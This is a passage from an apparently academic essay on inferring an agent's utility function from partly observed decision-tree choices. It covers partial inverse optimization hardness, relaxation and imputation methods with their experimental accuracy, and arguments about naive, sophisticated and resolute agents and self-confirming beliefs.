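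That result requires a complete solution. If the observer knows only part of it, they face a partial inverse problem, which can be much harder. Ley and Merkert (2024) say in *Solution methods for partial inverse combinatorial optimization problems* that the main difficulty is working out which of the possible completions will be optimal. For example, there are fast ways to find the set of links with the lowest total weight whose removal separates two points in a network. But the partial inverse version of this problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

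Completing a partly observed solution in whatever way looks best under a rough guess about the objective can make the guess harder to correct. Even the smallest adjustment that fits that completion may be much larger than another completion would require. Ley and Merkert show this in a small road network, where the observer knows part of a route and wants to make it belong to a shortest route by lengthening some roads. Choosing the completion that looks best under the original lengths leads to a total increase of 2*k* − 1, where *k* is the original length of one of the roads. With a different completion, the total is only *k* + 1. If *k* = 100, the totals are 199 and 101.

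Some problems have enough structure for a fast method. *Combinatorial Algorithms for Partial Inverse Min-Max Spanning Tree Problem* (2026) gives one for a problem about connecting all the points of a network, and its running time grows with the fourth power of the number of points. But for linear programs in general, Buchheim and Duer (2025) prove in *On the feasibility of generalized inverse linear programs* that it is NP-complete to decide whether any allowed objective makes a partly specified solution optimal, even if only one variable is specified.

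A version of their proof also works for decision trees, although their theorem isn't about them. The proof starts from 3-SAT, an NP-complete logic puzzle with *n* statements and a list of conditions. Each condition lists three items, each a statement or its negation, and holds if at least one of them is true. The task is to decide which statements are true so that every condition holds.

For each statement, create two outcomes, T and F, with unknown utilities between 0 and 1. Then suppose the observer sees the following choices, in a tree whose first chance node can lead to any of them:

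- For each statement, the agent prefers a coin flip between the best and worst outcomes to a coin flip between that statement's T and F. The utilities of T and F therefore add up to at most 1.
- For each condition, the agent prefers an equal chance of the three matching outcomes to a 1/3 chance of the best outcome and a 2/3 chance of the worst. The three utilities therefore add up to at least 1.
- The agent picks an option that gives the worst outcome half the time and otherwise leads, with equal probability, to one of *n* nodes. At each node it could choose between one statement's T and F. It turns down a lottery that gives the best outcome with probability 1/2 − 1/(8*n*) and the worst otherwise. The run then ends in the worst outcome, so the observer sees none of the *n* later choices.

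The last choice is optimal only if the larger of the two utilities at each node, summed over all *n* nodes, is at least *n* − 1/4. None of these utilities can exceed 1, so the larger one at every node must be at least 3/4. The smaller one is then at most 1/4, the same split as in the example tree. A statement counts as true if its T has the larger utility and false if its F does. Three utilities of 1/4 or less can't add up to 1, so every condition has at least one part that holds.

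Any utility function that fits the agent's choices therefore gives a solution to the puzzle. Conversely, any solution gives a utility function that fits, with 1 for the outcomes that match the solution and 0 for the others. So a fast general method for finding a feasible utility function could also be used to solve 3-SAT quickly. Without the conditions, the feasible set would have 2 to the power *n* separate pieces, one for each way of labeling the statements true or false.

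*Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design* (2022) studies the related task of designing rewards that steer an agent away from certain actions in a sequential problem. It uses a similar proof, based on an exact set cover problem.

### What exact solvers can do

These results concern the worst cases, and an observer can still get an exact answer when only a few observations are missing. For linear programs in a standard form with ℓ missing variables, Buchheim and Duer show that it is enough to check 2^ℓ easy cases. Ten missing variables give 1,024 cases, which a computer can easily check.

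When there are more gaps, solvers try to avoid checking every case. Ley and Merkert's method fills in one missing choice at a time and calculates a bound on how good any explanation with that choice could be. If the bound is worse than an explanation already found, the method discards every completion that includes the choice. Ley and Merkert report that this was competitive with a leading commercial-style approach, in which a general solver works on a single large reformulated problem. In *Solving the Partial Inverse Knapsack Problem* (2025), they use such a reformulation for problems in which an agent packs a limited space with the most valuable items. They mention explaining partly observed decisions as one use for partial inverse problems.

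The reformulation replaces each "or" with a variable that can be only 0 or 1. In the example tree, let *z* be 1 if the agent would take M at N and 0 if it would flip the coin. After seeing *a* and then the worst outcome, the observer can write everything they know about *x* as

¾*z* ≤ *x* ≤ ¼ + ¾*z*.

This gives the lower interval when *z* = 0 and the upper one when *z* = 1. A larger tree would need one such variable for each unvisited node behind a chosen option, and the solver would have to search through their combinations.

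*Branch-and-bound algorithms for the partial inverse mixed integer linear programming problem* (Wang, 2013) covers a broader class in which even the ordinary problem is hard. Its algorithms always finish in finitely many steps, but Wang expected them to be much slower than solving the ordinary problem, and in his experiments they ran in reasonable time only on small cases.

The search is slow because *z* must be either 0 or 1. If *z* could also take any value in between, a single linear program would be enough, but the observer would learn nothing about *x*. For example, with *z* = 1/2, the inequalities allow every *x* from 3/8 to 5/8, even though no agent with such an *x* would have picked *a*.

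## How do algorithms handle the branches they have not seen?

An exact solver has to consider each possible choice separately at every unvisited node behind a chosen option, which soon takes too long. Learning algorithms avoid this search by removing the maximum over the agent's choices at these nodes. They either replace it with a linear upper bound (a relaxation), or guess what the agent would have chosen and treat the guess as an observation (an imputation).

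Chajewska and colleagues used relaxation in 2001. Hansen and colleagues reused their bounds in a 2004 method called FLUF ("FLUF Learning Utility Function") and developed two imputation methods in 2005. The 2005 work is a master's thesis from Aalborg University rather than a peer-reviewed paper, so its experiments warrant some caution.

Lazzati and Metelli mention two later contributions to the same line of work, by Shukla and colleagues (2017) and Lei (2020), but object that such methods cover only fairly coarse sequential problems, such as decision trees. Their own analysis of what an observer can identify assumes that the observer knows the agent's complete policy, so there are no missing choices to fill in.

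### Utilities built from shared parts

The observer can simplify the problem before dealing with any missing choices. As Hansen and colleagues describe the 2001 method, the utility of each outcome is a weighted sum of smaller utilities, with a weight of zero for any that don't apply to that outcome. If all the smaller utilities that apply to an outcome on an unvisited branch also occur on visited branches, the observer can learn that outcome's utility without seeing the agent reach it.

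Suppose a person's utility from a job is the sum of one part for salary and another for location. Her choices so far imply that, compared with a low salary at home, a high salary at home is worth 0.6 more to her and a low salary abroad is worth 0.3 more. She has never had to decide about a high salary abroad, but the observer can add the two differences and infer that it is worth 0.9 more than a low salary at home.

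This calculation is reliable only if the parts add up. If she wants the high salary mainly to buy a house near her parents, it will be worth much less to her abroad. The algorithm can't detect from her earlier choices that the assumption is wrong, because any utilities for the other three outcomes fit an additive pattern.

Data on other people can help the observer decide how to split a utility function into parts that add up. In *Utilities as Random Variables*, Chajewska and Koller looked for this additive structure in a database of people's utility functions for prenatal diagnosis. They treated the population as a mixture of groups with statistically similar utilities, and reported that they could then estimate a person's utilities from significantly fewer questions.

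Shared parts don't help in the example tree because it has only one unknown utility. In the larger problem that Hansen and colleagues used for most of their experiments, the agent's utility was the sum of a part with four possible values and a part with 21, so the observer had to learn 25 numbers instead of 84.

### Replacing the maximum with a bound

At N, the agent can take M or flip the coin. An observer who doesn't know which it would choose can still list the probability of each outcome under both options and note the highest and lowest probability for each outcome.

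| At N | Best | M | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take M | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Flip the coin | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Highest | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Lowest | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the best outcome has utility 1 and the worst has utility 0, the row of highest numbers gives a bound of *x* + 1/2. The true continuation value is max(*x*, 1/2), because the agent can take M or flip the coin but not both. The bound adds the two values instead of taking the larger one.

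In a longer tree, the observer works backward as usual. At chance nodes they average the coefficients, and at decision nodes where they saw the agent choose, they keep the coefficients of the chosen option. They take the highest or lowest number in each column only at unvisited decision nodes. The result is linear because these steps use the known probabilities but none of the unknown utilities.

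The observer then requires the chosen option's upper bound to be at least as large as each rejected option's lower bound. The agent's true utility function always passes this test. If the chosen option is at least as good as a rejected one, replacing the chosen option's value with an upper bound and the rejected option's value with a lower bound can't reverse that.

After *a* and an early loss, the test is

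1/4 + *x*/2 ≥ 3/16 + *x*/4,

which holds for every *x* from 0 to 1. The observer learns nothing, although the exact inequality rules out half of the range.

A relaxed inequality can exclude utility values only if, for at least one outcome, the lowest probability under the rejected option is higher than the highest probability under the chosen one. Depending on the choice at N, option *a* can give the best outcome with a probability of up to 1/4, M up to 1/2 and the worst outcome up to 3/4. The corresponding probabilities for *b* are all lower, at 3/16, 1/4 and 9/16, so the inequality excludes nothing when the agent picks *a*. If *b* instead gave the best outcome with probability 0.3 and the worst otherwise, picking *a* would imply *x* ≥ 0.6, but the relaxed inequality would give only *x* ≥ 0.1.

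The relaxation also loses information when the agent picks *b*. The lower bound on *a* is then zero, so the test is 3/16 + *x*/4 ≥ 0, which again excludes nothing. The observer could have found the exact answer, 1/4 to 3/4, by solving only two linear inequalities.

The two-situation example from Hansen and colleagues has the same problem. When the observer sees the choice in A but not the one in B, the upper bound on the chosen first option has coefficients of 0.15, 0.475 and 0.525 for the three utilities. The lower bound on the rejected option has 0.10, 0.19 and 0.29. Each coefficient in the upper bound is larger, so the first choice excludes nothing. (Hansen and colleagues do get an inequality that excludes some utilities. For the rejected option, though, they use the lottery that the agent turned down in A, not the one it took.)

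### Why the zero point matters

The bounds are valid only if no utility is negative. FLUF meets this condition by keeping all utilities between 0 and 1, but the condition is easy to overlook because the exact inequalities don't depend on where the observer puts the zero point.

Suppose the observer describes the same agent on a utility scale from −1/2 to 1/2, so that M has utility *x* − 1/2. The coin flip at N is then worth 0, and the "upper bound" on N is *x* − 1/2, which is below 0 for any agent that would flip the coin. The test at the root becomes *x* ≥ 3/4. Relabelling the scale has removed the interval from 0 to 1/4, and the observer would conclude that the agent must like M. On a scale from −1 to 0, no value of *x* would pass the test.

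The coefficients of an exact inequality sum to zero, but those of the relaxed inequality for *a* sum to 1/2. Adding a positive constant to every utility therefore makes the relaxed inequality easier to satisfy.

### Using a prior

The observer often needs a single utility function rather than a set. Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000) used a prior, a probability distribution over a person's possible utility functions, to decide which questions to ask that person. According to Hansen and colleagues, the 2001 method also starts from a prior and uses it to find a likely function within the feasible set.

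To combine a prior with inequalities, the observer gives zero probability to every utility function that violates an inequality and scales up the rest so that the total probability is 1. This is hard to calculate with a formula when many utilities are unknown. The simplest alternative is to draw many utility functions from the prior and discard those that violate an inequality.

In the example tree, an observer who uses the relaxed inequality rules out no values. A uniform prior therefore stays uniform, leaving half of the probability on values between 1/4 and 3/4, which can't explain the choice of *a*. With the exact inequality, the probability is split equally between values below 1/4 and values above 3/4. The mean is 1/2 in both cases, even though the agent can't have that value.

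A different prior can favour one explanation over the other. Suppose the observer expects M to be fairly attractive and gives *x* a probability density of 2*x*. Before the agent chooses, the lowest quarter of the range has probability 1/16 and the highest has 7/16. After the agent picks *a*, these become 1/8 and 7/8. The highest quarter is still seven times as likely as the lowest because every agent in either quarter would have picked *a*, so the observer's preference for one explanation comes entirely from the prior.

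The mean of 1/2 can still be the right utility to use when advising the agent, even if it wrongly predicts what the agent will do. Suppose the observer has a uniform prior and must commit to a full plan on the agent's behalf, without being able to ask what it wants at N. Under that prior, *a* followed by M is worth 1/4 on average, as is *a* followed by the coin flip, while *b* is worth 5/16. The observer should therefore pick *b*, even though they know the agent would not. The agent can do better with *a* because it knows *x* and would choose accordingly at N.

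### The centre of the largest sphere

FLUF uses an influence diagram, which shows each decision and each chance event once. A decision tree repeats each one for every history that can lead to it. For example, ten chance events that have two outcomes each and always occur in the same order need ten nodes in an influence diagram and 1,023 in a tree.

FLUF also leaves out any part of the history that doesn't affect the agent's best choice, so one observation can cover many histories. The example tree suits this format less well because only one of its branches has a second decision, so the observer would have to add artificial nodes to even it out. According to Hansen and colleagues, the two formats lead to the same feasible set if the observer divides the utilities into the same parts.

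FLUF doesn't need a prior. It returns the centre of the largest sphere that fits inside the relaxed feasible set and the 0-to-1 limits. A linear program finds this centre by maximising the radius *r*, subject to the point being at least *r* away from every boundary. Relaxation adds utility functions that don't fit the agent's choices. Hansen and colleagues expected these to lie near the boundaries, so they chose the centre.

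In the example tree, after the agent picks *a* and loses early, the relaxed set runs from 0 to 1, but the values that fit what the observer saw are near the ends. The "sphere" is the whole interval, and its centre is 1/2. FLUF therefore returns a utility function under which the agent would have picked *b*, although the observer has just seen it pick *a*. If the observer didn't fix the best and worst outcomes in advance, the centre would give all three outcomes a utility of 1/2, which would make the agent indifferent between them.

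Hansen and colleagues tested how often FLUF makes this kind of mistake. They gave it 200 observed runs of a simulated agent, one at a time, and after each one checked how many of the runs so far it could reproduce. FLUF got both of the agent's decisions right in about 80% of those runs, averaged over 30 repetitions. An exact method would reproduce all of them, so the relaxation causes the other 20% to fail.

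### Guessing the missing choice

If the observer guesses the missing choice, they can again use the exact inequalities for a full strategy, but the result then depends on the guess. Hansen and colleagues thought that random guesses would usually be wrong, so they based theirs on the choices the observer had seen.

Their first method, Utility Iteration, guesses what the agent would do from a provisional utility function:

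1. Write down the exact inequalities for all observed choices at the last decision, where there is nothing to fill in.
2. Take the centre of the largest sphere in the feasible set as the provisional utility function.
3. Go back one decision. For each later situation in which the observer hasn't seen the agent choose, fill in what an agent with the provisional function would do.
4. Add the inequalities for one observed choice at this decision, find the new centre, and fill in the later situations again before using the next observation.

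After *a* and an early loss, the observer has seen no choice at N, so the provisional value of *x* starts at 1/2. At that value M and the coin flip are equally good, and the program has to break the tie arbitrarily. If it fills in M, the feasible values are 3/4 to 1 and the new estimate is 7/8. If it fills in the coin flip, the feasible values are 0 to 1/4 and the new estimate is 1/8.

| Approach | Remaining values of *x* | Estimate | Choice this predicts |
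|---|---|---|---|
| Exact inequality, uniform prior | 0 to 1/4, or 3/4 to 1 | 1/2 | *b* |
| Relaxed inequality, uniform prior | 0 to 1 | 1/2 | *b* |
| FLUF | 0 to 1 | 1/2 | *b* |
| Utility Iteration, filling in M | 3/4 to 1 | 7/8 | *a* |
| Utility Iteration, filling in the coin flip | 0 to 1/4 | 1/8 | *a* |

Utility Iteration returns a value that explains what the agent did. But the range it infers is as narrow as if the observer had seen the choice at N, and may not contain the true value. If the program fills in M and the agent's true *x* is 0.1, the estimate is off by 0.775. FLUF's estimate of 1/2 is off by 0.4 in that case, and is never off by more than 1/2.

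More runs that end in an early loss won't correct the mistake. An agent with *x* = 7/8 would take M at N, so the program fills in M each time and no contradiction arises. The observer has to wait for a run that reaches N, where the program can replace its guess with the agent's real choice.

Utility Iteration does much better if the agent picks *b*. Suppose the agent picks *b* in two runs, and the program first fills in M. The inequality at the root is then *x* ≤ 3/4. The program adds no inequality at N for the choice it filled in, so the range is 0 to 3/4 and the estimate is 3/8. An agent with *x* = 3/8 would flip the coin, so the program fills in the coin flip for the second run, which gives *x* ≥ 1/4. It keeps both inequalities, so the final range is 1/4 to 3/4, which is the exact answer. Filling in the coin flip first leads to the same result.

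Both guesses are harmless here because the agent turned down both plans at N. If it had picked *a*, a wrong guess would have produced a false inequality.

### Guessing by resemblance

In an unvisited situation, the second method, Imputing by Comparison, picks the option whose outcome probabilities are closest to those of an option the agent actually chose at the same decision in another situation. It measures closeness by adding up the squared difference in probability for each outcome. It doesn't use provisional utilities.

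In the two-situation example, the agent chose probabilities of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 in A. The first option in B has probabilities of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, which is a distance of 0.18 from that choice. The second has 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6, which is a distance of 0.14. The method fills in the second option because it is closer.

Utility Iteration fills in the first lottery in B from the same observation. After the choice in A, its provisional utilities are about 0.31, 0.69 and 0.69, which make the first lottery in B worth 0.65 and the second 0.58. The disagreement between the methods does no harm in this example because the agent's first choice made B less likely, so both inequalities are true. Each method finds one of them, but the exact answer requires both.

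In the example tree, nobody has seen the agent make its second decision in any situation, so Imputing by Comparison has nothing to compare, and it has no rule for that case.

The method can also fail when it has something to compare. Hansen and colleagues point out that the worst option in a favourable situation may have similar outcome probabilities to the best option in an unfavourable one. The method would then fill in a choice that the agent would never make. They suggest comparing the rejected options as well, but leave that for future work.

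A wrong guess with either method can produce inequalities that no utility function satisfies, even when the agent has been consistent. The observer could try other guesses until some utility function fits, but Hansen and colleagues judged this too slow. When they assume that the agent's behaviour doesn't change, their programs delete the observation that revealed the conflict, so they may discard a choice the agent actually made and keep a wrong guess.

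### How well the methods predicted

Hansen and colleagues compared FLUF with the two imputation methods on a simulated agent that maximised expected utility. In the main problem, the agent first chose among four options and later among three, and the later choice could arise in more than 400 situations. Each experiment had ten repetitions of 200 observed runs. The methods used at most the latest 100 runs, and the researchers checked the methods' predictions against the agent's real utility function.

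When the agent's utilities stayed fixed, all three methods predicted the last decision correctly 98% of the time after about 40 to 50 observations. (These percentages count common situations more heavily than rare ones.) On the first decision, FLUF reached about 80% after only two observations and then stopped improving. Utility Iteration needed 35 observations but then stayed between 97% and 100%, and Imputing by Comparison did about as well. One would expect the methods to differ on the first decision, since it is the only one where the observer has to allow for unseen later choices.

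Most of FLUF's mistakes would lose the agent little expected utility. Hansen and colleagues also calculated the expected utility the agent would get from each predicted strategy, on a scale where the agent's own strategy scores 1. FLUF scored 0.98 and the imputation methods 0.99. An adviser might not care about these mistakes, but someone trying to anticipate an opponent's next move would.

They also tried agents whose utilities changed slightly after every run. These are the approximate accuracies for the first decision:

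| The agent's utilities | FLUF | Utility Iteration | Imputing by Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 80% | 97–100% | 97–100% |
| Each drifting steadily up or down | 60% | 80% | 80% |
| Drifting at random | 60% | 80% | 80% |
| Drifting within 20% of their starting values | 70% | 70% | 70% |

In another experiment, Hansen and colleagues added a third decision before the other two, which gave the observer even more unseen choices. When the agent's utilities stayed fixed, Utility Iteration predicted the new decision about 95% of the time. FLUF's accuracy varied between 40% and 80% and showed no sign of improving. Random guessing among the three options would have been right a third of the time.

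The speed results were more surprising, because relaxation is meant to save time. FLUF and Utility Iteration each took less than 40 minutes to process 200 observations of the original problem on a laptop, while Imputing by Comparison took up to ten hours. Hansen and colleagues then tried a problem with four decisions and 121 unknown utilities. For 200 observations, Utility Iteration took about 16 hours and Imputing by Comparison about 60. FLUF hadn't finished the first observation after half an hour, so they gave up on it.

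They blame the number of utilities, since FLUF has to calculate a separate coefficient for each one. But by their own formula, FLUF's running time grows only in proportion to that number, and the new problem had only about five times as many utilities as the old one. Their program may have been inefficient, so the experiment is weak evidence against relaxation in general.

The accuracy results favour imputation more clearly, but only when the observer has watched the agent many times. By then, real choices have replaced many of the guesses and narrowed down the utilities used to guess the rest. After a single observation, FLUF and Utility Iteration each predicted the first decision correctly about 60% of the time.

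## What must be assumed about choices the agent never had to make?

The agent never reached node N. The exact method values N at max(*x*, 1/2), and Utility Iteration fills in whichever option looks best there. Both methods assume that the agent would consider only what lies ahead if it reached N, that it foresees at the root what it would do at N, and that it holds the beliefs about that branch that the observer ascribes to it.

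A run that ends in an early loss tests none of these assumptions, but the observer's conclusions about *x* can depend heavily on them.

### What the agent expects of itself

Suppose the agent maximises expected utility at the root, but expects to take M at N with some probability *m* and to flip the coin otherwise. Option *a* is then worth *mx*/2 + (1 − *m*)/4.

If the agent expects to choose at random, *m* is 1/2 and *a* is worth 1/8 + *x*/4. Option *b* is worth 1/16 more whatever *x* is, so no value of *x* explains why the agent picked *a*. If the agent always takes M out of habit and knows this, *m* is 1, and picking *a* implies that *x* is at least 3/4. The observer then learns as much from seeing the agent pick *a* and lose early as from watching it take M.

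In general, the agent picks *a* only if

*x*(2*m* − 1) ≥ *m* − 1/4.

No *x* between 0 and 1 satisfies this when *m* is strictly between 1/4 and 3/4. So an agent that picks *a* must be at least 75% sure of what it would do at N, but the observer can't tell which option it expects to choose.

An observer who sees the agent choose *a* and assumes nothing about *m* still gets the same answer as before, 0 to 1/4 or 3/4 to 1. This is because choosing badly at N can only make *a* less valuable, so an agent that picks *a* when it expects to choose badly at N would also pick it if it expected to choose well.

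The same observer learns nothing from *b*, because an agent that expects to choose at random at N picks *b* whatever *x* is. Someone with *x* = 0.9 who knows that she can't resist a gamble also picks *b*, since *a* is worth only 1/4 to her and *b* is worth 0.4125. An observer who assumes that she would choose well at N will wrongly conclude that *x* is at most 3/4.

When unvisited nodes follow an option the agent rejected, they are easier to compute with than when they follow one it chose, but the observer has to rely more heavily on the assumption that the agent is rational. The linear inequalities for a rejected option hold only if the agent expected to choose well at the nodes that followed it.

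### Hammond's argument for looking only ahead

The economist Peter Hammond gave the best-known argument that an agent at N should ignore the rest of the tree. Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, derived expected utility maximisation from conditions on behaviour in decision trees. Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, restated the argument for trees with known probabilities. He starts with a behaviour norm, which is a rule for what to do at each decision node, and asks it to meet three conditions:

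- The norm covers every finite decision tree that could logically arise.
- Its recommendation at a node stays the same if you cut away everything except that node and what follows it.
- If two trees make the same lotteries available, the norm leads to the same lotteries in both, however the trees arrange the decisions.

Hammond calls the last condition consequentialism. The one before it is often called separability.

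Part of the example tree shows how the argument works. Suppose an agent that starts at N takes M over the coin flip. If we add a fair chance node before N, so that half the time the agent gets the worst outcome and never reaches N, then by separability it still takes M when it does reach N. We can then replace this tree with a single choice between two lotteries, one with a 1/2 chance of M and the other with a 1/4 chance of the best outcome, with the worst outcome otherwise. These are the same lotteries as in the tree with the added chance node, so by consequentialism the agent must pick the one with M. Halving the chances of both prizes has not changed its choice, as the independence condition requires.

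Hammond shows that the three conditions imply a complete and transitive ranking of lotteries that satisfies independence. They imply expected utility maximisation if the agent's behaviour also doesn't change abruptly when probabilities change very slightly. Without this last condition, the agent might care first about the probability of the best outcome and use M only to break ties. Such an agent would pick *a* and flip the coin at N, which gives it the best outcome with probability 1/4 instead of 3/16. An observer could explain these choices as expected utility maximisation with any *x* from 0 to 1/4, so they wouldn't reveal the agent's actual rule.

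Hammond considers separability "almost tautological". An agent at N can decide only about the rest of the tree, so a different recommendation made earlier does not bind it. If the agent had resolved to flip the coin and cares about keeping its resolutions, Hammond would count keeping or breaking that resolution as part of the outcome.

This answer protects the theory but makes the observer's job harder. Suppose M has utility *x*₁ when the agent takes it at N and *x*₂ when it comes from option *b*. After *a* and an early loss, the observer knows that

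½ max(*x*₁, 1/2) ≥ 3/16 + *x*₂/4.

This rules out some pairs of values, but either utility on its own could be anything from 0 to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same worry about redescribing outcomes in general, since doing so can explain away any violation of expected utility theory. Hammond accepts that consequentialism becomes a tautology if outcomes can include anything. It has content only once someone fixes what counts as an outcome, and an observer needs to do this before looking at the agent's choices.

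### Machina's argument for looking back

In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, Machina (1989) defended agents that violate independence. In one of his examples, a mother has one treat and two children. She would rather toss a coin for it than give it to either child outright. After the toss, she gives the treat to the winner. If she considered only what lay ahead, she would face the same choice as before and want to toss again. She doesn't, because the loser has already had a fair chance.

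One could count getting the treat after a fair toss as a different outcome from getting it without one. That makes the mother an expected utility maximiser again, but it adds unknown utilities.

Machina's argument also applies to agents that simply dislike risk in a way that expected utility can't represent. Imagine a pessimist who values an option at 0.3 times its expected utility plus 0.7 times the utility of the worst outcome it could lead to. (Huntley and Troffaes (2011), in *Normal Form Backward Induction for Decision Trees with Coherent Lower Previsions*, use a formula of this kind for agents that only partly trust their probabilities.) Let *x* be 0.2. If the pessimist considers only what lies ahead of N, M is worth 0.2 and the coin flip 0.15. But from the root, every plan could end in the worst outcome, so the values are:

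| Plan | Value to the pessimist at the root |
|---|---|
| *a*, then the coin flip at N | 0.075 |
| *b* | 0.07125 |
| *a*, then M at N | 0.03 |

The best plan is to pick *a* and flip the coin, but at N the pessimist would prefer M. On Machina's account, the agent should judge each option at N as part of the whole lottery starting at the root. The agent has borne a 50% risk of the worst outcome, and that risk still counts even though the outcome didn't happen, so it flips the coin as planned.

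In *Are Bygones Bygones?*, Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer (2010) tested whether people take such risks into account, using 377 participants. Some chose straight away between £8 for certain and an 80% chance of £14. The others could make the same choice only if they first survived a random draw, or a series of six draws, with a 25% chance of survival overall.

| What came before the choice | People who made the choice | Share taking the gamble |
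|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48 | 56% |
| One risky draw | 50 | 48% |
| Six risky draws | 46 | 52% |

The differences were not statistically significant. In a questionnaire afterwards, however, the same people's hypothetical choices clearly violated independence. About 53% preferred an 80% chance of £12 to a certain £8, but 88% preferred a 4% chance of £12 to a 5% chance of £8. If they had evaluated the real choice from the start of the tree, as Machina suggests, many more survivors should have gambled. With about 50 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect, but probably not one of 35 percentage points. Only four of the 144 people who made the choice mentioned the past when they explained it.

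The experiment supports the observer's assumption that people at N would look only ahead. Cubitt and colleagues discuss a conflicting study of the game show *Deal or No Deal*, by Post and colleagues, in which contestants' willingness to take risks seemed to vary with their earlier luck. Contestants with different luck also faced different remaining prizes and offers, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of the past, and the experiment is better evidence. But an agent that looks only ahead may not carry out the plan it preferred at the root if it violates independence, so the observer also needs to know whether the agent foresees this.

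### Naive, sophisticated and resolute agents

Hammond credits Robert Strotz with the first formal study, in 1956, of agents who later depart from their plans. Such an agent can approach a decision tree in three standard ways.

A naive agent assumes it can follow any path through the tree, picks the plan that looks best now, and may abandon it later. A sophisticated agent predicts what it will want at later nodes and chooses with that in mind. A resolute agent, the kind Edward McClennen defended in 1990, picks the plan that looks best at the start and sticks to it.

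With *x* = 0.2, the naive pessimist picks *a* intending to flip the coin, but takes M if it reaches N. The resolute pessimist also picks *a*, and flips the coin if it reaches N. The sophisticated pessimist foresees that it would take M, which makes *a* worth only 0.03, so it picks *b*.

An observer who knows the pessimist's formula, but not *x*, would draw different conclusions about each type:

| What the observer sees | Naive | Sophisticated | Resolute |
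|---|---|---|---|
| *a*, then an early loss | 0 to 0.25, or 0.75 to 1 | 0 to 0.15, or 0.75 to 1 | 0 to 0.25, or 0.75 to 1 |
| *a*, then M at N | 0.15 to 0.25, or 0.75 to 1 | 0.75 to 1 | 0.75 to 1 |
| *a*, then the coin flip at N | 0 to 0.15 | 0 to 0.15 | 0 to 0.25 |
| *b* | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.15 to 0.75 | 0.25 to 0.75 |

The resolute agent's ranges are the same as an expected utility maximiser's. Every plan in this tree could end in the worst outcome, so the pessimist ranks plans at the root by expected utility, and a resolute agent never revises that ranking.

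The observer can make a much bigger mistake with a naive agent. If they see it pick *a* and then M, they will conclude that *x* is at least 0.75, when it could be 0.2. They make this mistake even though they have seen the agent choose at every node, because the two choices don't belong to one plan. But if the agent loses early, its choice at the root supports the usual conclusion, because the agent believed that it would carry out its plan.

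These differences appear only because the pessimist gives the worst outcome a weight as high as 0.7. If the weight were below 0.5, the observer would draw the same conclusions from the behavior of all three types in this tree. The pessimist's preferences would still violate independence, but they would not change any choice at the root. The observer can therefore tolerate some departures from expected utility here, although a tree with different probabilities might be more sensitive to them.

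For larger trees, Huntley and Troffaes study when an agent that lacks precise probabilities can work backward and still arrive at the strategies it would choose if it compared all strategies at the start. They prove that this works for some decision rules but can fail for others, such as picking the option with the best worst-case expected utility. If the agent uses this rule, the observer can't infer its plan by backward induction without also assuming that the agent is sophisticated.

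Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent has to be sophisticated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy favours sophistication because it is hard to see what it would mean for an agent to choose against its own preferences just to follow a plan. If the agent values keeping its commitments, its preferences should already reflect that. Defenders of resolute choice can reply that sophisticated agents do worse by their own standards. The sophisticated pessimist chooses *b*, worth 0.07125, although *a* with the coin flip would have been worth 0.075. Some agents that violate expected utility would pay to avoid free information. An observer might wrongly infer from such a payment that the agent dislikes the outcomes the information could lead to.

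Hammond uses this problem to argue for expected utility, since an expected utility maximiser with stable utilities never has to avoid its own later choices. Thoma (2017), in *Advice for the Steady*, disputes that this makes expected utility a requirement for everyone. She argues that the standard defences switch between treating an agent's goal as satisfying its preferences among options and treating it as satisfying the more basic desires behind those preferences. In her view, the basic desires are the right standard, and under that standard separability is required only of agents that also want their choice dispositions to remain stable over time and across contexts.

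If Thoma is right, an observer who knows only that the agent pursues its goals well can't infer what it would do at N. The observer also needs evidence that the agent is steady in Thoma's sense, such as similar choices in similar situations with different histories.

### Beliefs that nobody corrects

Even an expected utility maximiser with perfect foresight of its own choices may be wrong about the tree. Let *q* be the probability that the agent assigns to reaching N after picking *a*. The true probability is 1/2, but the agent's choice depends on *q*, because the agent values *a* at *q* × max(*x*, 1/2).

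| The agent's *q* | Values of *x* at which it picks *a* |
|---|---|
| 0.35 | None |
| 0.45 | 0 to 0.15, or 0.9375 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 to 0.25, or 0.75 to 1 |
| 0.55 | 0 to 0.35, or 0.625 to 1 |
| 0.75 | All |

An agent picks *a* whatever *x* is if its *q* is 5/8 or more, and always picks *b* if its *q* is below 3/8. The choice at the root is informative about *x* only when *q* is between these limits, and even then a small error in *q* moves the boundaries noticeably.

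Experience can correct the agent's belief about how often *a* leads to N only if the agent picks *a*. An agent that starts with *q* = 3/4 and repeatedly picks *a* will reach N in only about half of its runs and can lower its estimate. Now suppose another agent has *x* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.3. It values *a* at 0.27 and *b* at 0.4125, so it picks *b*. It then learns nothing about how often *a* leads to N, so it can keep picking *b* forever. If it knew the true probability, it would value *a* at 0.45 and switch.

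Drew Fudenberg and David Levine's *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (1993) studies this situation in games. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player does what is best given their beliefs, and nothing they observe contradicts those beliefs. But they may be wrong about how other players would respond to moves that nobody makes. In the example tree, chance takes the place of the other players.

An observer who watches the second agent pick *b* a thousand times might well assume that such an experienced agent knows the tree. They would then wrongly conclude that *x* is between 1/4 and 3/4, when its true value is 0.9. An agent rejects an option based on what it expects to find there, which may differ from what is there. The agent might also be mistaken about its options at N. If it doesn't know that M is available there, it values *a* at 1/4 however much it likes M.

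When an agent has long experience, the observer therefore has more reason to trust its beliefs about options it keeps picking than about options it never tries. An agent that cared about future runs might try option *a* a few times to learn how good it is, but if it was already confident that *a* was worse, it might not think the experiment worthwhile.

### Beliefs and utilities together

If the observer doesn't know *q*, they have to infer both *q* and *x* from the agent's choices, and a single choice can't determine both. Every *x* from 0 to 1 fits the choice of *a* for some *q*, and the same is true of *b*. The observer can rule out combinations, such as *q* = 0.5 with *x* = 0.5 after *a*, but not any value of *x* by itself.

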